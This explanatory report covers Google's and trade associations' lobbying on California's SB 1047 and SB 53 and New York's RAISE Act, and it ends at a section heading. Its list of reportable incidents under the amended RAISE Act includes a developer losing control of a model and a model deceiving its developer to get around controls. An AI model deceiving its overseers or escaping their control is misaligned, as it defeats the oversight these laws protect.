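# Google's lobbying on state frontier AI bills, from California's SB 1047 to New York's RAISE Act

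## The three bills and how companies lobby on them

Between 2024 and 2026 the legislatures of California and New York passed three bills on the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI models. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024. A year later he signed a narrower successor, SB 53. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law in December 2025, and the state replaced its text the following March. All three bills put duties on the handful of companies that build frontier models and deal with very large harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision.

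Google is one of those companies. Its parent is Alphabet, a holding company in Mountain View, California, whose AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, develops the Gemini models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), gives Gemini 2.0 as an example of a frontier model, along with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

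In May 2024, three months after SB 1047 was introduced, Google DeepMind published the first version of its safety framework, a developer's written policy for testing its models for catastrophic risks and handling those risks. The framework lists levels of capability at which a model could do severe harm without extra protections, and describes how DeepMind plans to test for them. So for most of this period, Google was already voluntarily producing the kind of document that all three bills would require.

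### The timeline

- 7 February 2024: Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047, according to Bustamante's *[US] California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (2024). The state Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1.
- 15 August 2024: Wiener amended the bill heavily, after what Tech Policy Press called industry engagement. The Assembly passed it on 28 August (48–16) and the Senate approved the changes a day later (30–9).
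- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoed it, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).
- 7 January 2025: Wiener introduced SB 53, by the dates in Open States' *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).
- 27 March 2025: Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in New York. Both houses passed it on 12 June, as Open States' *S 6953* (2025) shows.
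- 29 September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, announcing it in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).
- 19 December 2025: Gounardes and the Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, announced that Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025).
- 8 January 2026: Gounardes introduced the agreed rewrite in the Senate, the date on the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).
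- 27 March 2026: Hochul signed the rewrite, which BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) lists as chapter 96 of that year's laws.

### Whom the bills covered and what they required

Each bill used a different test to identify the largest developers. SB 1047 relied mainly on spending thresholds of $100 million to train a model or $10 million to modify one, as Andrews reported in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. SB 53 used computing power and company revenue. New York's RAISE Act initially used spending on computing power but later adopted SB 53's criteria, as the law firm Cooley described in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

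| Bill | Author | Whom it covered | Core duty | Fate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 | Wiener | Developers spending over $100 million to train a model, or over $10 million to modify one | Write and follow a safety and security protocol; take reasonable care against critical harm | Newsom vetoed it, 29 September 2024 |
| SB 53 | Wiener | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and comply with it (large developers); report critical safety incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |
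| RAISE Act, as passed | Gounardes and Bores | Developers with over $100 million in total spending on computing power for frontier models | Publish a safety and security protocol; hold back models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition of changes |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Gounardes (Senate bill) | As in SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and comply with it (large developers); report critical safety incidents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

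The figure 10^26 refers to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 1047 used it too, together with the $100 million cost test. This was a high bar in June 2024, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) described the bill's targets as models so advanced that nobody yet knew of one. SB 53 dropped the cost test and created the category of large frontier developer, a developer of frontier models with annual gross revenue above $500 million. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the total, so Alphabet's revenue puts Google DeepMind in this category whatever the laboratory earns by itself.

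SB 1047 would have regulated Google as a cloud provider as well as a developer. It would have required anyone operating a large computing cluster to check whether a customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model intended to do so. Google's cloud business rents out computing power on that scale. SB 53 has no such requirement.

SB 1047's "safety and security protocol" and SB 53's "frontier AI framework" are both safety frameworks, but the bills place different legal requirements on developers. SB 1047 would have required developers to take precautions against critical harm and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and then to do what they said. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause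 more than $1 billion in property damage.

Both SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act also oblige developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the amended act, names four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its outputs) or steals or alters them, and death or injury results;
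- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or suffers injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Other arguments were about who checks the developer, and when. SB 1047 would have required a third-party audit, in which an outside body checks a developer's safety practices. SB 53 also had an audit clause, due to start in 2030, until Wiener's September 2025 amendments removed it. SB 1047 originally gave the state considerable power to act against a developer for inadequate precautions before any damage had happened, which is called pre-harm enforcement. The August 2024 amendments reduced that power by limiting the attorney general's ability to seek civil penalties.

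Another objection is that states shouldn't regulate AI at all. Companies complain of a "patchwork" of differing state AI laws, a term Anthropic used even in its letter supporting SB 53. Many of them want federal preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state law on the same subject. Cooley noted in spring 2026 that the White House was urging Congress to pass such a law.

### Where a company can press in California

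In each house, a California bill goes first to one or more policy committees, which judge its substance, then to the appropriations committee if it would cost the state money, and then to a vote of the full chamber. If the second house changes the text, the first must vote again. The bill then goes to the governor.

Lobbying can start before any of this, in private meetings with the bill's author and its sponsors, the outside groups that help draft and promote it. These meetings rarely leave a public trace. SB 1047's sponsors were three advocacy organisations, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

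The policy committee leaves the fullest record of lobbying on a bill. Companies and associations write letters to the committee and may send a witness to the hearing. Committee staff then publish an analysis that quotes some of the letters and lists every position registered with the committee. The usual positions are support, support if amended, oppose, and oppose unless amended. An organisation that files "oppose unless amended" is against the bill as written but would drop its opposition if the bill's author made the changes it names, so it is often still negotiating.

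Committee staff also propose amendments, and a letter can lead to one its writer did not want. In June 2024 SB 1047 contained a "limited duty exemption", which let a developer avoid most of the bill's requirements by certifying, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22 because a developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet. The committee's staff quoted the letter and agreed that the clause was confusing. Their amendment removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to write a protocol and assess the model's risks.

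That analysis lists nineteen organisations that opposed SB 1047 and two more that opposed it unless amended. Nearly all were trade associations, which member companies fund to lobby for them as a group. The list includes TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the Flasher Barricade Association, a traffic-control group with no obvious stake in frontier AI. It does not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta (the owner of Facebook and developer of the Llama models) or Google, although Google did object to SB 1047 in its own name. A company may be missing from the list because it wrote after the committee's deadline, wrote directly to the bill's author, or left the matter to an association, whose letter doesn't show which members asked for what.

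Listed positions can also be out of date. Wiener amended SB 53 on 5 September 2025, the committee heard it again on 11 September, and the Assembly passed it the next day. The committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Google is not on that list either, while Anthropic is listed as a supporter.

The appropriations committee officially reviews bills for cost, but it can also block or amend them. It holds expensive bills on a "suspense file" and decides them in a batch without further testimony, so bargaining over them happens outside its hearings. SB 1047's largest rewrite came at this stage, on 15 August 2024, and Bustamante described it as a response to industry advice. Once a bill reaches the floor, lobbyists mostly try to win individual members' votes, though a bill's author can still accept late amendments.

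Once both houses have passed a bill, California's governor may sign it, veto it or let it become law without a signature, but cannot edit its policy terms. Companies and associations write to the governor asking him to sign or veto it. In 2024 the deadline for bills passed at the end of the session was 30 September, according to CalChamber (2024), which left about a month to lobby the governor. The Chamber of Commerce was among the organisations that urged a veto during that month, as Engadget reported in *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

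### New York's longer negotiation

In New York, much of the process can remain after both houses pass a bill, because the legislature does not have to send it to the governor straight away. As MultiState explained in *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026), the governor can ask lawmakers to hold a bill until later in the year, which in effect gives her until the end of December to decide. The RAISE Act passed on 12 June 2025 and reached Hochul on 9 December, 180 days later.

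The governor and legislative leaders use those months to bargain. Like California's governor, New York's cannot edit a policy bill, but can threaten a veto and offer to sign in exchange for a chapter amendment, a later bill making changes agreed with legislative leaders. Hochul set out such changes in her approval memo for the RAISE Act and concluded, "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill." The memo appears in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), an account of the signing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Until the legislature passed the promised amendments, the original text remained law, and the deal depended on legislative leaders keeping their word.

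This means a company's most valuable lobbying happens at a stage with no hearing and no published drafts. New York has no equivalent of California's committee analyses, which quote letters and list positions. Letters to the governor's counsel may later become public in the "bill jacket", the file the state keeps on a bill after the governor has acted, but conversations do not. The amendment bill's main terms were already settled when it appeared in January 2026. It passed the Assembly on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. Anyone looking for industry's influence on the rewrite therefore has to look mainly at the second half of 2025, the period with the thinnest public record.

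### What lobbying disclosures record

Both states require some public disclosure of lobbying. In California, companies that employ lobbyists report every quarter to the Secretary of State. Each report lists the lobbying firms the company hired, the bills it lobbied on and the amounts it paid. New York's lobbyists report every two months to the state's Commission on Ethics and Lobbying in Government, and their clients report twice a year. Those filings list clients, bill numbers, payments and the officials or offices the lobbyists approached. Both states count pressing a governor to sign or veto a bill as lobbying, so even New York's closed negotiations should leave some record of spending.

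The filings don't show what a company asked for. If Google lists SB 53 in a quarterly report, that is good evidence that it lobbied on the bill, but it could have been trying to defeat the bill, asking for one definition to change, or privately telling the bill's author that it could accept the text. The filings also omit the amendments that lobbyists proposed. The spending totals are hard to interpret because a large company may lobby on dozens of bills in the same period and does not have to divide the total among them. Trade associations file under their own names, so their filings, like their letters, don't show the views of individual members.

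These gaps matter for claims about how much the industry spent. When they announced the RAISE Act's signing, Gounardes and Bores said that tech lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to defeat or weaken the bill. They named no company and cited no filing. The figure may well be right, but it is an estimate of the whole industry's spending by its opponents, and it doesn't show what Google spent or wanted.

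## Google's own case against SB 1047

By mid-August 2024 Google had written to California lawmakers that SB 1047 would make the state "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* quoted the line days before the Assembly Appropriations Committee voted on the bill. The Markup called Google's letter lengthy, but its full text doesn't seem to be public. The quoted line is therefore most of what anyone can quote as Google's own case, and it doesn't identify which clauses Google wanted changed.

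Observers found it unusual that Google opposed the bill in its own name. Lovely (2024), in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, wrote that Google and Meta had taken "unusually strong positions" while other companies let trade associations speak for them or asked for a weaker bill. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* described months of "rare intense pushback" from Google and Amazon, which the group said usually hide behind associations. Lovely and Consumer Watchdog both favoured the bill, so their descriptions should be treated with some caution. Google's opposition itself isn't in doubt, and SiliconANGLE (2024), a technology news site, also reported it on 15 August.

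Google wasn't on the June list of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It reportedly registered as "oppose unless amended" with the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which heard the bill next, but this is unconfirmed. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* dates the Judiciary Committee's analysis to 1 July. If Google did register that position, there is probably a list of the amendments it wanted.

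There is even less evidence of Google's own case from the last stage. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024) presented a coalition's objections to Newsom in September. Google may have sent him its own letter, but none has surfaced.

### Who spoke at the hearings

Nobody spoke for Google at either of the Assembly's two policy hearings. Each side could bring two main witnesses, who had about two minutes each. Everyone else could give only a name, an organisation and a position.

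CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024) is a transcript of the first hearing, on 18 June. The opposition witnesses were Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce and a scientist from a San Diego weather-forecasting company. The scientist conceded that the bill wouldn't cover the company's current model, but expected the costs of regulating large models to reach small firms that build on them. Trade associations including TechNet and the Chamber of Progress then stated their opposition. The committee approved the bill 8–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*.

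The opposition witnesses at the second hearing, on 2 July, were Laura Bennett, for the Chamber of Commerce, and Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of the AI company Databricks. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024) also records a lobbyist stating the opposition of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so a company could oppose the bill in its own name. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 9 votes to 1.

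No frontier developer testified against the bill, so legislators put some good questions to witnesses who couldn't answer them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, asked why companies that would have to comply with the European Union's AI Act should find California's bill unreasonable. Daylami said the Chamber hadn't had time to compare the two. When Bauer-Kahan pressed her on what federal rules were enforceable, Daylami said it was too early to speak for her members. In July Assembly Member Damon Connolly asked the opposition witnesses whether they had signed the industry's voluntary safety commitments and, if not, why not. Google could have answered that, but the reply came from Stoica, a professor, who talked about research benchmarks.

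The detailed arguments against SB 1047 come from other opponents. They all relate to Google's complaint about California, and Google may well have shared them, but the wording isn't Google's.

### Liability for other people's misuse

Opponents complained most about holding developers responsible for harm that other people do with their models. Bennett said SB 1047 was like making the designer of a powerful engine certify that nobody could use it to build an unreasonably dangerous car, then holding the designer liable for the results even if the engine had no defect. The weather scientist gave the example of a dry-day forecast, which helps a land manager prevent a wildfire but also helps an arsonist choose when to start one.

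Wiener replied that developers already faced a much broader risk. Under ordinary tort law, anyone harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer for compensation, whatever the model's size. Only the attorney general could sue under SB 1047. The bill didn't impose strict liability, which would have made developers pay even if they had acted reasonably. Wiener said he had refused requests to include strict liability and a state licence for large models. As for the engine, he pointed out that society holds a reckless driver responsible and still expects the manufacturer to follow a safety protocol when designing the car.

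The comparison with tort law is fair but limited, because the bill would have added new liability for developers on top of the old. When Joe Patterson, the privacy committee's vice chair, asked whether the bill would stop other lawsuits, Wiener said it wouldn't.

Wiener also understated what the attorney general could do. He told the June hearing that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe had happened and the developer hadn't done its safety evaluation. But according to the privacy committee staff's summary, the attorney general could also act on "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". Penalties could reach 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model with $100 million of such costs, that is $10 million and then $30 million. Running the tests would not have been a complete defence either, because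 the bill also required reasonable safeguards and banned the release of unreasonably risky models.

Some of the best evidence for the misuse objection came from the committee's own staff and concerned fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. Under the June text, the original developer stayed responsible for a covered model (one above the bill's thresholds) until someone else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly a third of the computing power that made a model covered, but far less can change a model's behaviour. The staff cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. They compared this with OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning begins to alter a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. On those numbers, someone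 could change a model using one 65-millionth of the amount of data it was originally trained on, and the original developer would still be responsible for the result.

The staff doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across that whole range. Their amendment let a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, revise the threshold starting in 2027, which mostly postponed the problem. In August Wiener added a spending test, but the original developer would still have been responsible for versions that others spent less than $10 million fine-tuning.

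This mattered most to companies that publish their models' weights, since they can't control what others do with the models afterwards. Google had published the weights of BERT, an influential language model, in 2018. But The Markup reported that Meta had gone further than its competitors in releasing its main models, so Meta had more to fear from this clause than Google did.

### Vague standards

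The Chamber of Commerce told the privacy committee that the bill's requirements were vague and perhaps technically infeasible. Much of this dispute was about the phrase "reasonable assurance". Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a protocol giving reasonable assurance that the model wouldn't pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Bennett said this amounted to a guarantee that developers would have to make under penalty of perjury. Wiener called that "simply untrue" and said developers had to test their models, certify that they had done so, and take steps to reduce any serious risk they found.

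The bill's text supports Wiener here. Lovely quoted its definition, under which reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". But that definition only rules out certainty. The company, the new agency and eventually a court would have had to work out how much testing was enough, with large penalties at stake. In August Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a more familiar legal standard, and dropped the perjury clause.

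The committee's staff also found drafting faults. Under the June text, developers had to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model, and the staff quoted a dictionary to show that this might only require them to try not to release one. Another clause excluded harms that would have been about as easy to cause without the model. The staff pointed out that this might exclude a stabbing spree by a robot, because its maker could have stabbed people just as easily without it.

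Fixing these faults generally made the bill stricter. For example, "refrain" became a flat prohibition. Daylami acknowledged that the new structure was more straightforward, but said the changes did very little to address the Chamber's fundamental concerns. She was also unhappy that the Frontier Model Division could now change the threshold for a covered model. The privacy committee answered that the agency would have to follow scientific evidence and accepted standards, and that only the legislature could alter the $100 million minimum.

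Daylami objected more specifically to the requirement that developers be able to switch a covered model off completely, saying this could cut off harmless products built on it. The staff had already narrowed the duty to models and copies that the developer controls, and made clear that the switch could be in the hardware instead of the model. The narrower duty helped open-source developers, who lose control of a model once they publish it. It did less for a company that runs its own models and sells access to them, since switching off a model would still interrupt every customer who used it, including the harmless ones.

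When Assembly Member Jacqui Irwin asked what the tests involved, Wiener called on Chris Painter, policy director of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and took no position on the bill. Painter estimated that testing at the time took less than ten weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and several million. For a model that cost $100 million to train, he put that conservatively at a single-digit percentage of the training cost. He added that methods were still developing and that costs would vary between firms. Even so, these sums are small for Google, which supports Wiener's guess that companies really objected to the liability.

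### Would AI companies avoid California?

Google's own words are available on only one point, the risk that developers would leave California. Daylami made a similar argument in June, saying that a business deciding where to develop AI might choose a neighbouring state without these rules. Wiener called this a red herring. The bill covered any developer doing business in California, wherever it trained its models, so a company that moved to Miami, his example in July, would escape the bill only by also giving up its Californian customers. He also said that people had predicted an exodus over the state's 2018 privacy law and that it never happened.

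Google had complained about "development and deployment", and Wiener's point about Miami is a good reply only on development. If the duties depend on where a developer's customers are, the developer gains little by moving its engineers, but releasing a model in California still becomes more burdensome than releasing it in a state with no such law. A company could respond by delaying products in California or not releasing them there. That would be costly in what Lovely described as the world's fifth-largest economy, and it's hard to imagine Google doing it for long.

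Google's comparison with the rest of the world is more doubtful. Bauer-Kahan said that, as she read the EU's AI Act, it would require significantly more of companies than SB 1047 would, and Wiener agreed. The EU's computing threshold was also lower, at 10^25 operations against California's 10^26. Daylami had heard that SB 1047 went further in some respects, but couldn't say for certain which. Google had written only that California would be "one of" the least favourable places, which could be true even if Europe was worse. But a company already preparing to meet the EU's rules would have done much of the work needed to meet California's.

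Stoica went further at the July hearing, predicting that if the bill passed, everyone would be using open-source models from overseas, probably from China, within a year, and that researchers would leave to work under fewer restrictions. A ranking he had helped create already placed three Chinese models among the top six open models. Wiener answered that he had amended the bill in direct response to open-source developers, who wouldn't have to be able to shut down a model they no longer possessed or be responsible for one that someone else had changed enough. Newsom vetoed the bill, so its effect on open-source development was never tested.

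One association, the Chamber of Progress, made almost the opposite argument from Google's. It told the privacy committee that SB 1047 would entrench the largest developers, which include Google, by giving special treatment to their models and to those built on them. Both complaints could be true if the bill hurt every company but hurt newcomers more, though Google would then have gained an advantage over newcomers.

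Google's cloud business gave it another reason to see California as a less attractive place to operate. Besides checking their customers, operators of large computing clusters would have had to keep records for seven years, publish a uniform price schedule, and be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train a covered model. The bill also planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which The Markup described as an alternative to the handful of big companies that sell cloud services. Google didn't mention any of this in its one quoted sentence, but it's a plausible motive that a developer without a cloud business wouldn't have had.

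### Known and hypothetical risks

Some opponents thought the bill was aimed at the wrong dangers. Stoica said lawmakers were regulating hypothetical risks with hypothetical tests, and that nobody had regulated cars in 1900. He wanted the state to pay for research and publish good benchmarks first. Companies would then compete to do well on them, and lawmakers could make testing compulsory later if companies didn't test voluntarily. The weather scientist wanted the state to rely on laws against particular abuses, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and not regulate the underlying technology.

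Wiener replied that by the time government regulated cars, in the 1960s, a massive number of people had died. He thought lawmakers had made the same mistake by waiting to regulate data privacy and social media. He pointed to other bills then before the legislature that addressed AI harms people were already suffering, such as deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination.

The privacy committee's staff acknowledged that the risks were uncertain. The most advanced models of the time used about a tenth of the computing power at which the bill would apply. The staff thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and said that models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless. Critics were right that SB 1047 would have done little about the risks of existing models, but it was meant for later ones. The main disagreement was over whether to write the rules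 before anyone could measure the danger.

Google was badly placed to argue that the risks were too speculative to legislate about. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone can believe that and still think a state law is the wrong response. The staff quoted the statement in full and named Hassabis among the signatories.

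### What Google had already promised

Supporters most often replied to these objections that companies had already agreed to do most of what the bill would require. The staff wrote that the required risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines, "as well as procedures these developers already claim to implement". Ari Kagan, testifying for one of the bill's sponsors, said that Google, Meta and OpenAI had promised similar action at an international AI summit in Seoul a month earlier. Google DeepMind also had its own safety framework by then.

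Wiener said a law was still needed because nobody knew who would run these companies in a year or five years, or what profit pressures they would face. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation sponsored the bill, told the Judiciary Committee that Meta and Microsoft had disbanded teams working on responsible AI and that safety staff had been leaving OpenAI, but he gave no such example for Google.

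The voluntary promises are strong evidence that Google considered this kind of testing possible and worth doing, but the bill would have added other obligations. Google could rewrite its own framework whenever it liked, whereas the June version of SB 1047 would have required it to certify its compliance to the state every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. From 2028 it would also have needed a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before releasing a covered model. The staff's description of what companies already did covered risk assessments but none of these requirements. Wiener went further, telling the Judiciary Committee that safety evaluations were "all we're asking folks to do". Google may have sincerely supported the testing and objected to the rest.

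### The employees who backed the bill

Some of Google's own staff disagreed with the company in public. On 9 September 2024, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta issued a statement supporting it, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks". Their experience at the companies building those models gave the statement some weight against the claim that the dangers were merely hypothetical.

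The total covers four companies, includes people who had already left, and is small compared with the number of people who work at them, so it doesn't measure opinion inside Google DeepMind. Prominent former Google researchers were divided too. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped found modern AI, supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li, once chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, opposed it.

SB 1047 would also have stopped developers from silencing or punishing employees who warned the state about dangerous models. In June, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google had called for stronger whistleblower protections, arguing that existing law dealt with illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated. Soon afterwards, the privacy committee recommended expanding the bill's protections. The Markup found that the big companies had said little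 about these clauses in their letters to lawmakers, and Google declined to comment when The Markup asked about them.

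## Trade associations in Sacramento and Google's record on SB 53

Only one sentence of Google's letter against SB 1047 is public, but the trade associations' letters are available in full. The associations lobbied the Senate, then the Assembly and finally Newsom between March and September 2024. The California Chamber of Commerce led the main coalition. Eight associations signed the coalition's letter of 26 March, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024). Fourteen signed its veto request in September, including the National Venture Capital Association and a group for land title companies. The Chamber of Progress, a tech association, wrote its own letter in March. In August it and seven other groups, including the tech association NetChoice, asked Newsom for a veto.

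The associations raised many objections but relied mainly on two claims. They said that developers would have to certify a model before training it, and that the law should regulate the use of AI rather than its development.

### Certifying a model before training it

The March 2024 version of SB 1047 provided for a "positive safety determination", in which a developer certified to the state that a model was safe. The developer had to rule out, with a reasonable margin for safety, that the model had a "hazardous capability", such as helping someone create a biological weapon. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to demonstrate it. The developer had to make this determination before training began.

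This order created the catch-22 that the coalition complained of, because developers would need the certificate to train a model but would need to test a trained model before they could honestly sign the certificate. The coalition said this would prevent companies from training frontier models altogether. Two weeks earlier, the Chamber of Progress (2024) had complained that developers would have to rule out harms before anyone could know what the model could do.

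They were right about the order of events, but the claim that training would stop was probably exaggerated. In the June text, at least, a developer needed the certificate only to get the limited duty exemption. The catch-22 made that exemption nearly useless, but a developer that couldn't sign the certificate could still legally train the model under the bill's full duties.

The privacy committee's June 2024 amendment, which removed the exemption, largely addressed this argument. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the remaining duty before training was to create "good governance programs". The final bill would have required a developer to write its safety protocol before training and assess the model's risks before release, when there would be a model to test. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, sent to Assembly members in August, conceded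 that amendments had "touched on" the timing of training and the penalty of perjury. The Chamber didn't repeat the catch-22 argument there or in its veto request.

### Regulating uses instead of development

The other argument was an objection to the bill's whole design, so no amendment could have met it. A frontier model has a huge number of possible uses, most of them harmless, and someone who wants to do harm has to choose a harmful one and act on it. The developer usually doesn't know who that person is or what they intend, and may have no control over the model once someone else has modified it. On this view, the law should punish the wrongdoer or set rules for risky applications, because duties on the developer make every use more expensive, including the harmless ones, and do nothing to deter the wrongdoer.

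All the associations made some version of this argument. CCIA argued in its letter that liability should fall on "the user who intended to do harm". NetChoice (2024) and its co-signers told Newsom that the supporters' good-faith amendments hadn't fixed the bill's basic problem, which was that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". In its veto request, the California Chamber of Commerce gave the example of a third party who fine-tunes a model on chemical or biological weapons data that the original developer never used. It said the developer would have to make guarantees about what such people might do years or even decades later.

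This argument is good when applied to ordinary crimes such as fraud, where the police can catch the offender and a court can order compensation. It is much weaker for the harms SB 1047 covered. Punishing someone who has already released a pathogen does little for the victims. Some of the harms in the bill also need no wrongdoer, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without human supervision, so there would be nobody to punish under a law against misuse.

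NetChoice's joint letter answered that these harms were "entirely theoretical", since nobody had used a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) to cause mass casualties. Nobody had, but there was already some experimental evidence of the risk, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarised in its September analysis of SB 53. In 2022 researchers rewarded an AI system for designing drugs for toxicity instead, and within six hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students without specialist training used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens and obtain instructions for making them within an hour. Neither exercise shows that a novice could have made a working weapon, and the committee's staff wrote that the risk existed "at least in theory".

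The Chamber's coalition also complained that SB 1047 defined covered models by size and would miss smaller models that might be more dangerous. This fits badly with its main argument, that the law should regulate uses rather than models. The complaint makes more sense if some regulation of models is legitimate and the dispute is about which ones. Newsom drew on both points in his veto message, objecting that the bill ignored whether companies deployed a system in high-risk settings and that it ignored smaller models. But he rejected the view that California had no role.

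The associations were more open than Google about the cloud business. The Chamber's coalition said that operators of computing clusters would have to collect personal data from prospective customers and predict whether they meant to use the cluster to deploy a covered model. It warned that customers would move to cloud companies outside the United States. NetChoice and its co-signers pointed out that the average market price of cloud computing, which SB 1047 used to measure the cost of training, is hard to determine because large customers negotiate their own prices and discounts. As cloud providers, Google, Amazon and Microsoft would all have gained if legislators had dropped these clauses.

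### Google's ties to the associations

Google is a member of at least one of these associations and has paid at least two others. Google and OpenAI are members of the Chamber of Progress, according to *Six states, one playbook*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. California lobbying filings cited in The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially* show that in 2025, up to September, Google reported paying the California Chamber of Commerce almost $100,000 to lobby and TechNet $2,500. The Markup also found that the Connected Commerce Council, which lobbies in the name of small businesses, lists Google and Amazon as funders and partners.

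These payments don't show that Google agreed with any particular letter. The California Chamber lobbies on a wide range of bills, and its spokesman wouldn't discuss Google's money with The Markup. Sean McMorris, of the watchdog group California Common Cause, told The Markup that the payments deserved close scrutiny because outsiders can't tell which bill they were for.

The members of an association can also disagree. The July 2025 letter on SB 53 from the Chamber's coalition had a section on "areas of competing viewpoints in industry", where the coalition warned legislators to take these differences seriously to avoid giving some companies an advantage over others. Google could have been on either side of any of those disputes, so the fact that it helped pay for the Chamber's and TechNet's lobbying isn't enough to treat their arguments as its own.

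### What the associations wanted from SB 53

In its September 2024 veto request, the California Chamber of Commerce said its coalition would "even support" a state executive order or a bill the following year, perhaps one that built on new federal safety standards. SB 53 was a fair test of that offer. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom set up an expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Fei-Fei Li led with two others. The group reported in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow its recommendations.

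SB 53 met less resistance than SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) heard it on 16 July. The staff analysis lists six opponents, compared with 21 for SB 1047 at the same committee a year earlier. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA, TechNet and the Insights Association, which represents market researchers, registered as "oppose unless amended". No frontier developer registered against the bill.

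The Chamber's coalition took a much friendlier tone than it had in 2024 and made specific requests, chiefly that SB 53 cover models according to the risk they pose, regardless of the developer's size. It gave the example of DeepSeek, a relatively small company that had built a highly capable model. Newsom's own expert working group supported this position, having described general thresholds based on the developer as "generally undesirable". The change would not have exempted Google from the bill, but it could have brought some of Google's smaller competitors under it.

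However, the coalition drew on the working group's advice selectively. The experts had also emphasised independent evaluation and suggested wider protection for whistleblowers, but the coalition wanted the whistleblower clauses narrowed.

The coalition also wanted developers to publish less detail. It compared publishing a company's cybersecurity practices to a bank posting the locations of its security cameras online. The concern has some merit, but the July bill already let developers redact what they needed to for security or to protect trade secrets, though the coalition thought this permission was too narrow.

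The Chamber of Progress was less careful in its letter. It criticized SB 53 for using a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, but the July text used computing power. The committee had proposed adding a $100 million threshold, but for annual revenue. The objection may have been left over from an earlier draft. The association also warned of a heavy burden on start-ups, though the bill applied only to developers training models with more than 10^26 operations.

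### How SB 53 changed between July and September

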